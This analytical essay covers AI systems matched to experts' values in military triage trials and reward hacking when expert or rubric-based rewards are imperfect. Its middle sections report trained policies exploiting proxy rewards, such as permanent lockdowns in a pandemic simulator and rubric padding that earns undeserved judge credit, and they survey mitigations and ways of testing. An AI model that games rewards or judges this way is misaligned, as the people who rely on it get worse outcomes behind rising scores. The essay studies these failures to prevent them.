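The programme's early trials gave weak results. In a test with 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between the match score and trust. After they revised the scenarios and the scoring, a closer match predicted trust for volume of life but not for quality of life, a preference for patients likely to recover good function. They then rescored the same data and found the relationship for both attributes. Changing the score after seeing the data makes a chance finding more likely, so the result needed a test on new participants.

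McVay and colleagues, who used different attributes, recruited 75 military medical personnel, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. Each participant answered the dilemmas and then rated their trust in AI decision-makers that matched their own profile well, matched it badly or had no target profile. A closer match predicted higher trust, with a correlation of 0.22 for matching on one attribute and 0.23 for matching on several, so the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings.

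When participants had to choose between a matched system and the baseline without a target, they chose the matched one in 85% of 256 choices. Kitware also gives 85% as the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60%. The strong preference is compatible with the weak correlation. Some people probably rate every system high and others rate every system low, which obscures the effect of the match. Having each person choose between two systems removes that difference.

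But a forced choice doesn't let anyone refuse both systems. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 lay participants three AI advisers' answers to everyday dilemmas and let them reject all three advisers. Participants did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult and in 38% of choices about which adviser could act for them. When they let one act, they showed no clear preference for the adviser that matched both their values and the decision those values favoured. However, they had not seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks, so the study does not directly test the medics' result.

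The 85% therefore shows which AI the medics preferred, not how often they would let an AI decide. DARPA originally planned to include a human triage professional's decisions for comparison, but the results presented in 2026 compare only AI systems.

The researchers also tested whether answers to written dilemmas predict behaviour in virtual reality, a more realistic setting. Participants' profiles predicted the order in which they treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they labelled patients by urgency, how close they stayed to patients and how they reacted to threats. The presentation does not report effect sizes. The results suggest that the profiles reflect more than how people answer questionnaires, although nobody's life was at risk in virtual reality either.

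British military medics took part in similar trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence research laboratory, Dstl, they completed desktop and virtual-reality scenarios and then decided whether to delegate to another "medic". Only afterwards did they learn that this was an AI either matched or mismatched to them. Concealing this kept their opinions of AI from influencing their answers, but the trials therefore cannot show whether they would knowingly delegate to an AI. In April 2026, UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that analysis of the results was still under way.

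### Trusting a system that shares one's mistakes

None of these trials measured whether patients would have done better under the matched system. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and contrasts this with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) calls trust "the central metric". But someone can willingly delegate to a system that makes bad decisions, especially if they would have made the same ones.

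A pilot study from the programme suggests that this kind of trust requires little expertise. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) gave triage dilemmas to 263 civilians with no medical training. The participants then rated decision-makers that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices agreed. The correlation between agreement and trust was 0.15 in one group of participants and 0.22 in the other. People who could not tell good triage from bad seem to have valued agreement about as much as the medics did, although the comparison is rough because the studies scored the match differently.

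Suppose a medic wrongly believes that patients with a certain wound cannot be saved. A system that leaves those patients until last will seem trustworthy to that medic because it makes the same mistake. If the medic's trust ratings were used as the reward, training would reinforce the mistake, and a system that treated those patients correctly would score lower.

The programme replies that competence is a separate requirement. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", and DARPA (2024) wants AI that people can trust "and not be foolish to do so". *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* supports the distinction with a formal argument. Someone deciding whether to delegate to a system should weigh how closely it shares their values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions it can take. Delegating every kind of problem to it would require a near-perfect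 match in values and complete trust in its beliefs.

This reply is convincing where someone can test competence separately. Triage partly allows this, because doctors have standard scores for injury severity. Cohn and colleagues added such scores to their scenarios to make the trade-offs clearer to participants. Designers could also remove every option that falls below a medical standard and use the match only to choose among the rest. In ALIGN's dilemma, the system could then treat the other person first only if the thief could safely wait. Designers of a system matched to a nuclear strategist would have no equivalent of an injury score.

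### Choosing whom to match

Matching a system to one expert avoids averaging different experts' judgments, but someone still has to choose the expert. In the coastal evacuation, the system would send everyone over the bridge if matched to any of the six experts who preferred it, and inland if matched to any of the four who objected. In the US trials, participants judged systems that researchers had matched to them. That makes sense for a medic delegating their own work, but a government's decisions affect millions of people who did not choose the expert.

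An expert's profile can contain forecasts as well as values. Merit focus is mostly a question of values, so a responsible official can reasonably set it. Search or stay also depends on a forecast of how many casualties remain undiscovered and how long the known patients can wait, and a matched system would copy that forecast along with the values. Because experts on rare crises seldom get feedback on their forecasts, designers would do better to take values from an accountable official and forecasts from whoever has the best forecasting record.

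Some preferences should not be copied. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated, so a system that reproduced a medic's preference for their own unit could break the law. McVay and colleagues suggest that a future system could represent patients' own priorities in medical decisions, in which case it would be matched to the patient instead of the expert.

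Dstl hopes that such systems will apply an experienced medic's principles to the treatment of larger groups of casualties. They would also spread the medic's mistakes. If twenty medics work separately, one medic's blind spot affects only that medic's patients, but twenty copies of a system matched to that medic would repeat it with every patient they triage.

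## What optimisation does to an imperfect expert reward

An expert reward can closely match what designers want and still produce a bad policy, because training changes the behaviour being scored. Designers can check the reward only on behaviour they already know, such as past government plans or simulated decisions that experts have graded. Training then searches for the behaviour that scores highest, which may be something no expert has graded.

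In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give an example from a simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. When everyone drives normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a sensible reward. A policy trained to maximise average speed stopped a car on the slip road. Motorway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, but the cars behind the stopped one waited indefinitely.

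### A correlation that training breaks

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never useful, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and the comparison with the base policy excludes policies that are merely mediocre.

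Suppose epidemiologists grade each day of a simulated epidemic out of 10. They think about health and jobs but forget how much the public resents restrictions, which the true reward includes. The base policy produces four kinds of day:

| Kind of day | Share of days | Experts' grade (proxy) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few infections, light rules | 60% | 8 | 8 |
| Many infections, strict rules | 30% | 5 | 4 |
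| Many infections, light rules | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Few infections, strict rules | 1% | 9 | 0 |

Under the base policy, the experts badly misjudge only one day in a hundred, and their grades have a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward. Training on these grades would lead to permanent strict rules, which would keep infections low and make almost every day one that the experts badly misjudge. The average grade would rise from 6.48 to 9, while the average true reward would fall from 6.09 to 0.

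A reward model can fail in the same way. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if a model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε. A model that is accurate on the plans the base policy tends to produce therefore counts as a good proxy, no matter how wrong it is about other plans. Designers of a crisis policy can't measure even this accuracy directly, because they can test the model only against grades from the same experts, who may all have forgotten the public's resentment.

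### Strict rules when few people are ill

PandemicSimulator, which simulates a town, provides a measured example that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt first studied in 2022. The proxy reward covers infections, the strictness of the rules and how smoothly they change, but omits the political cost of restrictions, which the true reward includes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections, while the term that favours lighter rules has a weight of 0.1.

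Laidlaw and colleagues used a base policy that imitated a mixture of hand-written rules and real government strategies. They then trained a policy on the proxy alone. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which used the same two rewards, says the resulting policy keeps restrictions high even when infection rates are low.

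The true reward is negative here, so a figure closer to zero is better. The base policy scored −12.26, the policy trained on the proxy scored −29.57 (the median of five training runs), and a policy trained directly on the true reward scored −2.65. Laidlaw and colleagues plot the proxy rewards without listing them. In their plots, policies trained on a proxy usually reached situations that the base policy had hardly ever reached, where the proxy reward was high and the true reward was low.

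The researchers could measure this failure only because they had written the true reward themselves. No expert graded anything in the experiment. A government with only the proxy would have seen the score rise. Officials watching the simulated epidemics might still have objected to a lockdown when hardly anyone was ill, because that mistake is obvious. They would be less likely to notice a policy that threatened a rival slightly too often or evacuated one district slightly too late.

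### When the judge gives credit for nothing

A rubric divides the reward into many requirements, so forgetting one drawback may matter less. But a policy can exploit a rubric by getting marks for requirements it has not met, or by meeting the requirements while giving a worse answer.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions while an AI judge marked each answer against a rubric for that question. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading AI models also marked the answers, but its marks weren't used in training. The panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar benchmarks, but no human expert marked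 the trained models' answers.

To count the judge's errors, the researchers looked at the rubric items for which the policy had newly gained credit since the last check, 25 training steps earlier. They then calculated what share of that credit, by weight, the whole panel rejected:

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
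| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was undeserved. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. These rates are probably too low, because an item counted as an error only if no panel member approved it.

The errors were of three kinds. In 36% of them, the judge passed an item when the answer met only part of it. For example, it might pass an evacuation plan that names a shelter for hospital patients but doesn't say how they would get there, even though the item requires both. In another 35% of errors, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, so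 a better judge makes fewer errors of the same kinds.

Results on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, support the panel's verdict. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended, at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Designers without a trusted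 panel could use this gap to decide when to stop training. It probably would not detect a requirement missing from the rubric, because it is calculated using that rubric.

### Why rubrics encourage padding

A better judge does not help if the rubric omits something important. After medical training with the strong judge, the three panel models compared the trained model's answers with those of the untrained one. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings on a seven-point scale suggest why:

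| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers were longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. They had an AI model classify 12,956 rubric items, and items of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that required claims to be true or something to be absent carried only 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

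Under such a rubric, an extra sentence may earn a mark and rarely loses one. A policy that can't reliably pick the shelter an evacuation plan should name can list every shelter in the county and get the mark, even if half of them are in the flood zone, unless an item penalises that. Rubric writers can list what a good plan needs far more easily than every way a plan can go wrong.

Military planning rubrics would probably have a similar problem if designers used them for training. In MA-Bench, items that describe mistakes carry only about 13% of the total weight, although the benchmark's 3,000-word limit would restrain padding. Adding more items about mistakes would help, and so would penalising length.

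The evidence for this explanation is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on rubrics with a different balance of items. They also ran each configuration only once. The untrained model's answers may not have been better. The judges without a rubric were AI models, and a physician might accept a long answer that mentions a rare but dangerous side effect. HealthBench scores can't resolve this uncertainty, because the benchmark also gives most of its weight to what an answer contains.

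### Dropping rubric items at random

A policy can exploit a fixed rubric most easily when the same item earns marks at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and score only what remains:

reward = total weight of the remaining items met ÷ total weight of the remaining items

All answers to a question are scored against the same reduced rubric, so the algorithm can still compare them. The method needs no extra marking. A variant removes near-duplicate rubric items as a block. If two such items each had a separate 50% chance of removal, both would disappear only 25% of the time. Removing them as a block raises that to 50%.

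The researchers trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked them on separate benchmarks with a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. These are the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

| | Medicine, best | Medicine, late in training | Science, best | Science, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
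| About 30% of items removed | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% of items removed | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On the science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the items removed. In medicine, removing half the items did not help the smallest model. Stopping training at the peak would have worked at least as well as dropout, since the full-rubric model's best medical score was higher than either late score with dropout. But finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge. The training score is almost no help, as it averaged 98.0% with the full medical rubric and 97.6% with half of it removed.

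Dropout also leaves the balance of rubric items roughly unchanged. If 90% of a rubric's weight rewards adding content, about 90% of the remaining weight will still reward it after items are removed at random. Dropout makes particular shortcuts less reliable, but it can't add a penalty that the experts never wrote.

### Penalties for leaving familiar behaviour

Another approach is to keep the policy where the proxy is still a good guide. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this can protect the true reward even if nobody can observe it. Let σ_proxy and σ_true be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

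gain in true reward ÷ σ_true ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [gain in proxy reward ÷ σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

D = Σ (share of time under the new policy)² ÷ (share under the base policy) − 1

The sum runs over every combination of situation and action. Spending much more time on something the base policy rarely does makes D very large. In the example with four kinds of day, compare permanent strict rules with a policy that only replaces light rules with strict ones whenever infections are high:

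| | Gain in proxy | D | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules whenever infections are high | +0.36 | 0.12 | At least +0.08 | +0.27 |
| Permanent strict rules | +2.52 | 99 | No worse than −7.4 | −6.09 |

Training on the proxy alone would choose permanent strict rules. The theorem suggests maximising this instead:

proxy reward − λ × √D, where λ = σ_proxy × √(1 − r²)

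The penalty outweighs the gain from permanent strict rules but not the gain from the more modest change.

The usual penalty in training language models, β times a divergence, instead compares the two policies' choices in each situation, but not how often they end up in each situation. The two methods are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but small differences in choices can add up for a policy that acts every day. If the base policy has a 0.1% chance each day of starting a lockdown it never lifts, the chance over 120 days is 11%. Raising the daily chance to 1% leaves the policy almost identical on any one day, but raises the chance over 120 days to 70%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty from a very broad family based only on choices can guarantee an improvement in the true reward.

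Their experiments fit the theory. These are the true rewards with the best setting of each penalty, in the simulated town, in a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes, and in the traffic simulator:

| | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −12.26 | −72.6 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −29.57 | −599.0 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, penalty on choices | −12.20 | −73.4 | −1.29 |
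| Proxy, penalty on time spent | −10.24 | −47.6 | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −2.65 | −43.4 | −0.93 |

In the pandemic and insulin simulators, the penalty on choices prevented disaster but did not meaningfully improve on the base policy. The penalty on time spent improved on the base policy in all three simulators.

However, the researchers chose the best strength (λ) for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which nobody could do for a real pandemic, and a bad choice can make the true reward much worse. In the simulated town, one version of the penalty on time spent gave a true reward of −10.60 with λ at 0.012 but −58.08 with λ at 0.006, although results at the lower setting varied enormously between runs. The version based on D was much less sensitive. Its median true reward stayed between −10.99 and −10.68 for λ from 0.004 to 0.08.

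### Training for the worst plausible reward

The right strength depends on r, which is unknown whenever the true reward is. Liu and colleagues address part of this problem by considering every reward that has a given correlation with the proxy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If z is the gain in proxy reward divided by σ_proxy, the worst case is

gain in true reward ÷ σ_true = r × z − √(1 − r²) × √(D − z²)

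For permanent strict rules in the example, this gives a loss of 7.0 points, slightly closer to the actual loss of 6.09 than the earlier bound of 7.4. The method selects r without the true reward, by training at several values of r and keeping the policy with the best worst-case result, which for the simulated town came from r = 0.7. This does not reveal the real correlation, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled way to choose r exists yet.

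Their policies had better worst-case results than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The researchers also tested the pandemic and traffic policies on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each level of correlation. Their own policies' results were higher on average and varied less over a wide range of levels.

A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the strictness of the rules. This rules out absurd worst cases and shows which weights would make the policy perform worst, so experts could discuss whether those weights are plausible. But this version's advantage shrank when the true reward included a feature missing from the list, such as political cost in the simulated town. In a real crisis, designers most need protection from the effects of a feature they forgot to include.

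### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Penalties leave the faulty reward in place. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues try to correct it with a method called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It adds a learned correction to the designers' formula:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

The method repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run both this policy and the base policy in the simulator.
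3. Ask which of two runs is better, one from each policy.
4. Fit the correction to all the answers so far.

Many corrections to the reward would fit the same answers. If people prefer how the epidemic went under the base policy, the method could raise the reward for what the base policy did or lower it for what the trained policy did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add penalties that favour lowering, because otherwise the trained policy tends to copy the base policy and stop exploring better options. The penalties also discourage changes where the original formula already ranked the two runs correctly.

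In the simulated town, the policy trained on the repaired reward scored higher than the base policy under the true reward. After two rounds of repair, it also scored well above every alternative tested, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and using Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty. These results are averages over three training runs. Training for longer on the repaired reward did no harm in the town but eventually made the policy worse in the insulin simulator.

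A program, rather than experts, generated all of these comparisons from the known true reward, with some random error. It therefore always took political cost into account. A panel of epidemiologists might forget political cost, as the designers of the formula did, and then the repair would not fix the main fault.

The method also used far more comparisons than a panel could easily provide. Each round in the simulated town compared each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of the other, for a total of 6,241 comparisons. At two minutes each, these would take about 208 hours of expert time per round. Experts could instead rate each of the 158 runs once, and a program could derive the comparisons from the ratings.

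Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, given error-free answers about every possible pair of runs, the trained policy is at least as good as the base policy once it stops changing. This does not guarantee that it is the best policy. For example, one round of repair could produce a plan that beats existing practice while a much better plan remains untried. Every later comparison would then confirm the current reward, so nothing would prompt another correction.

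### When existing practice is wrong

Most of these remedies measure safety against the base policy, which in a crisis would usually be the existing plan. If that plan is poor, avoiding reward hacking is a low standard. A policy could lead to thousands more deaths than the best available plan and still pass, as long as the existing plan would lead to even more.

In the simulated town, training on the true reward improved on the base policy by 9.61 points, while training with the best penalty improved on it by 2.02, about a fifth as much. In the insulin and traffic simulators, the best penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement. The town's base policy, which imitated real governments among others, had more room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain why adjusting the penalty can't solve this. When the base policy is weak, a strong penalty keeps the new policy weak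 too, and a light one lets it exploit the proxy again.

Suppose governments usually lock down a week too late, as the UK did in March 2020 according to its Covid-19 Inquiry, and lock down early in only 1% of the epidemics on record. A policy that locked down early in 30% of epidemics would have a D of at least 8.5. For the theorem to guarantee any benefit, the policy's proxy reward would have to rise by more than 1.1 standard deviations if r were 0.92, or more than 2.5 if r were 0.5. If no government on record had locked down early, D would be infinite and the theorem would guarantee nothing. The penalty depends only on how unusual an action is, so it is the same for an early lockdown as for an equally rare permanent one.

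Reward repair depends less on existing practice being good, because it uses the base policy for comparison and doesn't require the new policy to stay close to it. In one test, it matched or beat the alternatives even when the base policy was random. But it needs people who can recognise when an unfamiliar plan is better, and experts who share the assumptions behind existing practice may not be able to.

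Designers can also broaden the base policy before training by adding plans that nobody has used, such as very early lockdowns or evacuations by unusual routes, and asking experts to grade them. Such plans then no longer count as extreme when the penalty is calculated. But the proxy has to track the true reward over a wider range of behaviour, including plans with which the experts have less experience. If their grades for those plans are less accurate, r falls and the penalty for leaving the base policy has to rise again.

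## Testing against the real events that do occur

Experts and simulators can share the same mistaken assumption, so designers need some real-world evidence. Crises are too rare for a full test, but designers can still learn something from past crises, smaller events and measurements of single quantities.

| Test | What goes in | What a pass shows | Where the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
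| Historical replay | The information officials had at each stage of a past crisis | The policy makes sensible choices in a crisis like that one | There are few cases, and a simulator has to supply the result of any new choice |
| Smaller events | Decisions about winter influenza, local floods or border incidents | The policy works at that scale | Resources run out and people behave differently in a larger event |
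| Component tests | A measurement of one thing the simulator assumes | That part is accurate under the conditions measured | An untested part can still ruin the result |
| Advance forecasts | Dated predictions of quantities that somebody will measure | The system predicts well what follows from the chosen action | Nobody sees what the other actions would have led to |

### How little five replays prove

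Suppose a policy handles five past crises without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − f)^5. The highest failure rate still compatible with it, at 95% confidence, makes that chance 5%:

(1 − f)^5 = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

The policy could therefore fail in up to 45% of crises. Longer records give tighter limits, but slowly:

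| Replays without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single failure among the five would raise the limit to 66%.

Past crises are not independent either. Two pandemics a decade apart may involve the same health service, the same advisers and the same plan, and officials change their behaviour after the earlier one. A common rough correction is

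effective number of cases = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × correlation between cases]

With a correlation of 0.5, five replays provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones, and the limit rises from 45% to about 83%. Designers may also have used the same cases to build the system. Kompella and colleagues fitted PandemicSimulator to the timing of Sweden's deaths, so replaying Sweden's first wave in that simulator would partly be a test on its own training data.

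A fair set of replays needs false alarms as well as disasters, because a policy that evacuates the city for every storm would pass any replay made up only of disasters. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes one such false alarm in 1998, when Hurricane Georges headed straight for Louisiana but veered away from New Orleans at the last moment.

The historical record contains only the results of what officials did. Suppose a policy agrees with the real government on 90% of its weekly decisions. If each week is independent, the chance that it agrees throughout a 17-week epidemic is 0.9^17, or 17%. From the first week the policy differs from the government, a simulator has to supply the consequences. If the policy then saves more lives in the replay than the government did, that advantage is a simulated result.

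### When everyone knows the ending

Experts who grade a replay usually know how the crisis ended, and people who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. An expert who knows that Hurricane Georges turned away may mark down a plan that evacuated New Orleans two days earlier, even if the forecasts at the time justified it. A reward model trained on such grades would learn to score plans partly on how events happened to turn out.

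Designers can limit experts to documents that existed at the time, with names and dates removed. But a specialist would recognise the Cuban missile crisis under almost any disguise. If designers change enough details to prevent this, the case becomes fictional, so the real outcome no longer applies.

During training, a language model may have read how a past event turned out. The policy can then recall the outcome instead of working it out, and so can an AI judge or referee. Researchers usually check for this *leakage* by comparing a model's forecasts of events before and after its *cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. If the model does better on the earlier events, they suspect it is recalling the outcomes.

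*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check can mislead. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which researchers take as a sign of leakage. This is probably harmless, because a model knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can never separate this legitimate knowledge from memory of the answers.

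They then estimate how much a partial memory helps. If w is how far the memory pulls a forecast towards the true outcome, from 0 to 1, then

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

reduction in squared error = honest squared error × w × (2 − w)

Suppose an honest forecaster would have given a 10% chance to an event that happened. The squared error is 0.81. A memory with w at 0.5 raises the forecast to 55% and cuts the error to 0.20, which is three quarters of the reduction that perfect memory would give. If the honest forecast had been 90%, even perfect memory could reduce the error by only 0.01. Leakage therefore helps most with events that surprised people and that the training data covered heavily, which include most of the crises anyone would want to replay.

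Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to measure leakage. The first looks for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, because the model can't have memorized later outcomes, while its legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The second compares the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers. Both methods worked on models in which the researchers had planted leakage. But they need many questions from before and after a cutoff, and famous crises are few and mostly long past. A model trained only on text from before 2020 could not have read about COVID-19, but it would be too outdated to substitute for a current one.

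Other researchers try to prevent leakage. *TEMPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason only from evidence that predates the case, and treats any leak as disqualifying. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) splits a model's reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each, and has the model write a new forecast from the claims that pass. According to the paper, telling a model to ignore later facts fails because models cannot reliably judge which facts are too recent. A model that remembers the outcome might still pass a date check by choosing early facts that point to it.

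The design of the test can also reveal the answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a web search limited to earlier dates returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. A replay that opens with a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan gives a similar hint, since few people would build a replay around an outbreak that died out.

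Designers can avoid most of these problems by using only events that happened after the model's training data ended. Few of those will be pandemics or major wars, so most of the testing will be on smaller events.

### From ordinary disease to a pandemic

Influenza returns every winter, and local floods and border incidents are far more common than catastrophes. A policy that advised on these smaller events would soon have a useful record. If it advised on 59 local floods without a failure, its failure rate in similar floods would probably be below 5%.

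That figure would not apply to a much larger flood, in which ten towns might need the same buses on the same night. Researchers can use winter influenza to test how well a policy predicts hospital admissions, but not whether people would obey a lockdown, because governments do not order lockdowns for influenza. In minor border incidents, both sides may want to avoid war, so a policy that always responds with a threat could look successful for years.

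The Global Health Security Index passed a test against ordinary events before a rare one, the pandemic, occurred. The Index was published in October 2019 and gave each of 195 countries a score out of 100 for its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. A panel of 21 experts from 13 countries developed its framework, which resembles a large rubric with 85 sub-indicators in six categories. Boyd, Baker and Wilson describe an earlier check against pre-pandemic data in *The Global Health Security Index*. For each additional 10 points on the Index, the proportion of a country's deaths due to communicable diseases was 4.8% lower.

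During the first months of COVID-19, countries that ranked higher on the Global Health Security Index seemed to do worse. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020. The United States was first on the Index but 32nd on results, and the UK was second on the Index but 35th on results. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the Index, had the best results. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41. However, the measure of results was crude because it gave recoveries as much weight as deaths. The data also included a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand.

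### Why the Index's critics and defenders disagree

Well-prepared countries tend to have older populations and to count deaths more completely, and both make their results look worse. Suppose two countries each have a million people and the same infection rate. The virus kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else, unless the country's response does better than that:

| | Older, better-prepared country | Younger country |
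|---|---|---|
| People over 65 | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected deaths | 2,400 | 975 |
| Actual deaths | 1,800 | 975 |
| Actual ÷ expected | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Recorded deaths | 1,800 | 488 |
| Recorded ÷ expected | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The older country has more deaths but did better for its age structure. If the younger country records only half its deaths, it appears to have done better even after adjusting for age.

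*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that a 10% higher Index score was associated with 3% more reported COVID-19 deaths after 300 days. The estimate changed to 7% fewer deaths after correcting for missing data, and to 10% fewer after also adjusting for age. Only the last estimate was close to statistically significant.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made a similar comparison across 183 countries. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. This measure depends less on how well a country diagnoses the disease. The correlation between the Index and the death rate was 0.11 before they adjusted for age and −0.39 afterwards, so after the adjustment higher scores went with fewer deaths. Some of the Index's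 makers took part in the study. Ledesma and colleagues report that the link disappeared when they used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which they say rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths.

The date of the comparison can also determine whether the evidence counts for or against an index. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared the Index's scores with death rates in major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55).

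Boyd and colleagues argue that islands had distorted earlier results. They found that higher 2019 Index scores predicted lower excess mortality in countries that are not islands. For a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score 10 points higher predicted about 27 fewer deaths per 100,000. On islands, the scores did not predict excess mortality, and average mortality was less than a third of that elsewhere. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* found lower excess mortality on islands that kept the strictest border controls for longer. Boyd and colleagues want future editions of the Index to put more emphasis on border control.

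Even a correct prediction may not show that preparation saves lives. In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher Index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers analyzed advanced and emerging economies separately. The Index may therefore partly measure wealth and good government, although a real effect is also harder to detect in smaller groups. The study also used the Index's 2021 edition, which came out after the pandemic had begun.

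The evidence now suggests a modest link between higher scores and fewer deaths in countries that aren't islands, though the cause is still disputed. Expert scores can also agree closely with each other without predicting outcomes well. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the Index with another well-known measure of preparedness and found a correlation of 0.82 between them. Their correlations with deaths up to July 2020 were only 0.31 and 0.37, and in the wrong direction, since higher scores went with more deaths.

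### Exercise Cygnus and the wrong disease

The Index placed the UK first in the world for rapid response. Three years earlier, British officials had concluded that the UK was not yet ready for the "extreme demands" of a severe nationwide pandemic, according to a finding quoted in The MJ, a magazine for local government. The finding comes from Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2023), which covers a command exercise on pandemic influenza held from 18 to 20 October 2016.

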